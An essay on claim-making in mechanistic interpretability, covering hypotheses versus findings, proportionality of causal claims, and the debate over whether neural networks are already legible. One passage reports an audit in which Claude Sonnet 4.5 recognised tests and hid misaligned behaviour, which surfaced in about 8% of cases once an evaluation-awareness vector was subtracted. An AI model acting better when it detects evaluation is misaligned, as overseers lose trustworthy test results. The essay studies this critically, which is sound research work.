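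This is a good argument for publishing bold hypotheses, but researchers don't have to present them as findings. They can state the finding and the hypothesis in separate sentences, side by side. For example, the finding about the Backup Name Movers was that the model does nearly as well after researchers remove the main Name Movers, and the hypothesis was that other heads take over. The hypothesis went well beyond the measurement, but it was useful because it implied a result that might not have occurred. Gong and colleagues later found that result by freezing the backups.

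### Judging claims by their usefulness

Some researchers prefer to judge interpretability by its usefulness. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up near-complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team now picks a real goal connected to the safety of advanced AI, then an objective proxy task to measure progress toward it. A proxy task is good enough if success on it would change the researchers' minds about whether they had made progress. The team also recommends trying simple methods such as prompting, probing and steering before inventing new ones.

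The main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's existing tests found no misaligned behavior because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic didn't need to know the full mechanism to subtract a steering vector for this awareness of being evaluated. When they subtracted it, misaligned behavior appeared in roughly 8% of cases.

The team's own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is a cautionary example. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and improved measures such as how well they reconstruct activations, without knowing what a given error meant for anything else. It learned more from testing a prediction that probes built on SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false.

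That prediction meets the reporting norms because it comes with a test it could fail, so the two approaches have more in common than the rhetoric suggests. They differ over whether passing a useful test is enough, and the Sonnet audit shows why it may not be. The 8% figure is informative only if subtracting the vector made the model less likely to treat a prompt as a test and didn't otherwise make it behave worse. If subtracting the vector also weakened good behavior in general, the figure would overstate the problem in ordinary use. Distinguishing these cases requires the usual controls, such as subtracting other vectors of the same size. A project's purpose determines how detailed its claims need to be, and the evidence must support that level of detail.

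Joshi and colleagues interpret the SAE probes similarly. In their view, the training data didn't constrain the features enough to determine which should carry over to new data, so good scores on familiar data couldn't have supported the wider claim.

A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that nobody could have foreseen the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work, so asking researchers to identify uses in advance discourages the most important research. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* does accept exploratory projects if they have a time limit and end with a proxy task as a check.

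### When the coarser claim is better

Some philosophers of causation think that a coarser claim can be better than a finer one even when the evidence is complete. In a well-known example from 1992, Stephen Yablo imagines a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. It sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. Saying that it pecked because the triangle was scarlet isn't exactly false, but it suggests that the pigeon would have ignored a crimson triangle. Saying that it pecked because the triangle was red fits what the pigeon does. Saying that it pecked because the triangle was colored is too coarse, since the pigeon doesn't peck at blue things.

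Yablo calls this fit proportionality. James Woodward later restated it in terms of interventions. In his version, a proportionate description of a cause conveys when the effect would have been different and leaves out distinctions that don't affect it.

For a network, this means testing two kinds of change to the proposed cause. A change within its category (scarlet to crimson) should leave the effect unchanged, and a change across the boundary (red to blue) should alter it. In the copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found, connections that appeared only in circuits for one band of word frequency helped almost as much with words from the other bands. The claim "these connections copy rare words" is therefore too specific, as "scarlet" would be if any red had the same effect. The coarser claim that they help to copy words describes them better.

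Yavuz found disjoint sets of neurons that each flip the model's answer when patched. The claim "Patching these four neurons flipped the answer" may be true, but it covers only one set. "The patch flipped the answer because its combined push exceeded the model's margin" also covers the other sets and predicts which untested sets should work.

Proportionality has limits as a guide. Which claim counts as proportional depends on the contrasts tested. An experimenter who shows the pigeon only scarlet and blue can't tell whether it responds to scarlet or to red in general. Likewise, the choice of donor prompts limits which claims an interpretability experiment can distinguish. The right level of detail also depends on the question. Someone who wants to edit the model needs to know which four neurons to change, even if changing other sets would also have worked. Finally, proportionality doesn't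 help choose between rival claims at the same level of detail, such as the two readings of the XOR network.

### Are neural networks already legible?

In October 2026, a dispute about wording grew to cover the whole field. Cammarata, the Goodfire researcher whose essay prompted the "Lion King" experiments, argued that networks can largely be understood as they are. The older view was that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts, a phenomenon called superposition, so researchers have to separate the concepts before they can understand the network. Cammarata helped establish that view but now believes he and others misread the evidence.

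Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. Cammarata reports that 99–100% of them are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. For the language model Qwen3-32B, the essay's preliminary estimate is that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

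The essay drew great enthusiasm and some sharp criticism. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings are understood. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

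The 90% and 0.01% figures don't necessarily contradict each other, because they measure different things. Cammarata's figure counts individual neurons that have one describable job. Hilton's concerns how the network works, which includes how neurons act together. In the XOR network, someone can know exactly when each of the two neurons is active and still not know which one computes NAND. As reported, Hilton's figure also has no unit. It could be a share of parameters, of computations or of behaviors, and nobody can check it without knowing which. Cammarata partly concedes Potts's complaint by calling the essay a working hypothesis, but its title, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, states the claim without that qualification.

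#### What counts as one job

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% is a rough figure, because it depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how weak an activation has to be before an analyst ignores it. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period. It also seemed to have unrelated uses until a closer look showed that it was often predicting the word "boat". The software had not detected this because it only examined the preceding text. Cammarata doesn't think a single score matters much, but included one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

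The hardest part of the thesis to test is the judgment that a neuron's various uses are related. Cammarata describes a pattern called recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects "iy" comes to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which contains no "iy". A famous InceptionV1 neuron that responded to both cats and cars was, on this account, responding to a V shape that they share. These explanations may well be right, but a clever analyst can find some link between almost any two things after seeing both, and then no neuron could count against the thesis.

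A fairly simple check is to show judges pairs of uses, some from the same neuron and some from different neurons, without saying which is which. If they find the mismatched pairs related nearly as often as the matched ones, the 90% reflects how readily judges see connections more than how the network is organized. Cammarata's account of training is easier to test as it stands, because it predicts that researchers can watch new uses grow out of existing ones. He reports seeing this everywhere he has looked.

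#### Versions that a test can check

Several people have since turned parts of the thesis into narrower claims. inneratom-ai tested sparsity across models by fixing the rise in loss at 2.9%, the figure Tigges and colleagues had measured in a single model. The share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Whether larger models are "cleaner" therefore depends on whether the word refers to the share or the number of neurons, which the essay's slogan leaves unspecified.

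Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. That supports Cammarata, though a neuron could still do different jobs on different occasions. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the token "John" both on a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel and on one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron adds the same token on both prompts, so it has two unrelated jobs only if judged by its inputs.

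The choice of prompts also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that the field set out to explain and anticipate problematic behavior in unexpected situations. A neuron that has one function on ordinary text might have another on the rare prompts that worry people most, and an audit of ordinary text would not detect the second function.

With these points included, the thesis could read: *In Qwen3-32B, on a stated sample of text and counting only activations above a stated strength, judges who don't know the source assign one job to at least 85% of neuron poles, and to a far smaller share of random directions in the same layers.* The 85% is again only an example. Tigges and colleagues' companion paper already includes random-direction baselines, so part of the comparison exists. This version of the thesis would be worth knowing if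 true, and it could easily turn out to be false.

The essay makes no claim about how neurons combine, which Cammarata acknowledges is an open question, according to *Media Monitor*. The hope behind it is that legible neurons will help people monitor and control AI systems, but this needs a separate test. Researchers would use only the neurons' descriptions to predict how changing several neurons together would affect the model's answers, and write down the prediction before making the change.
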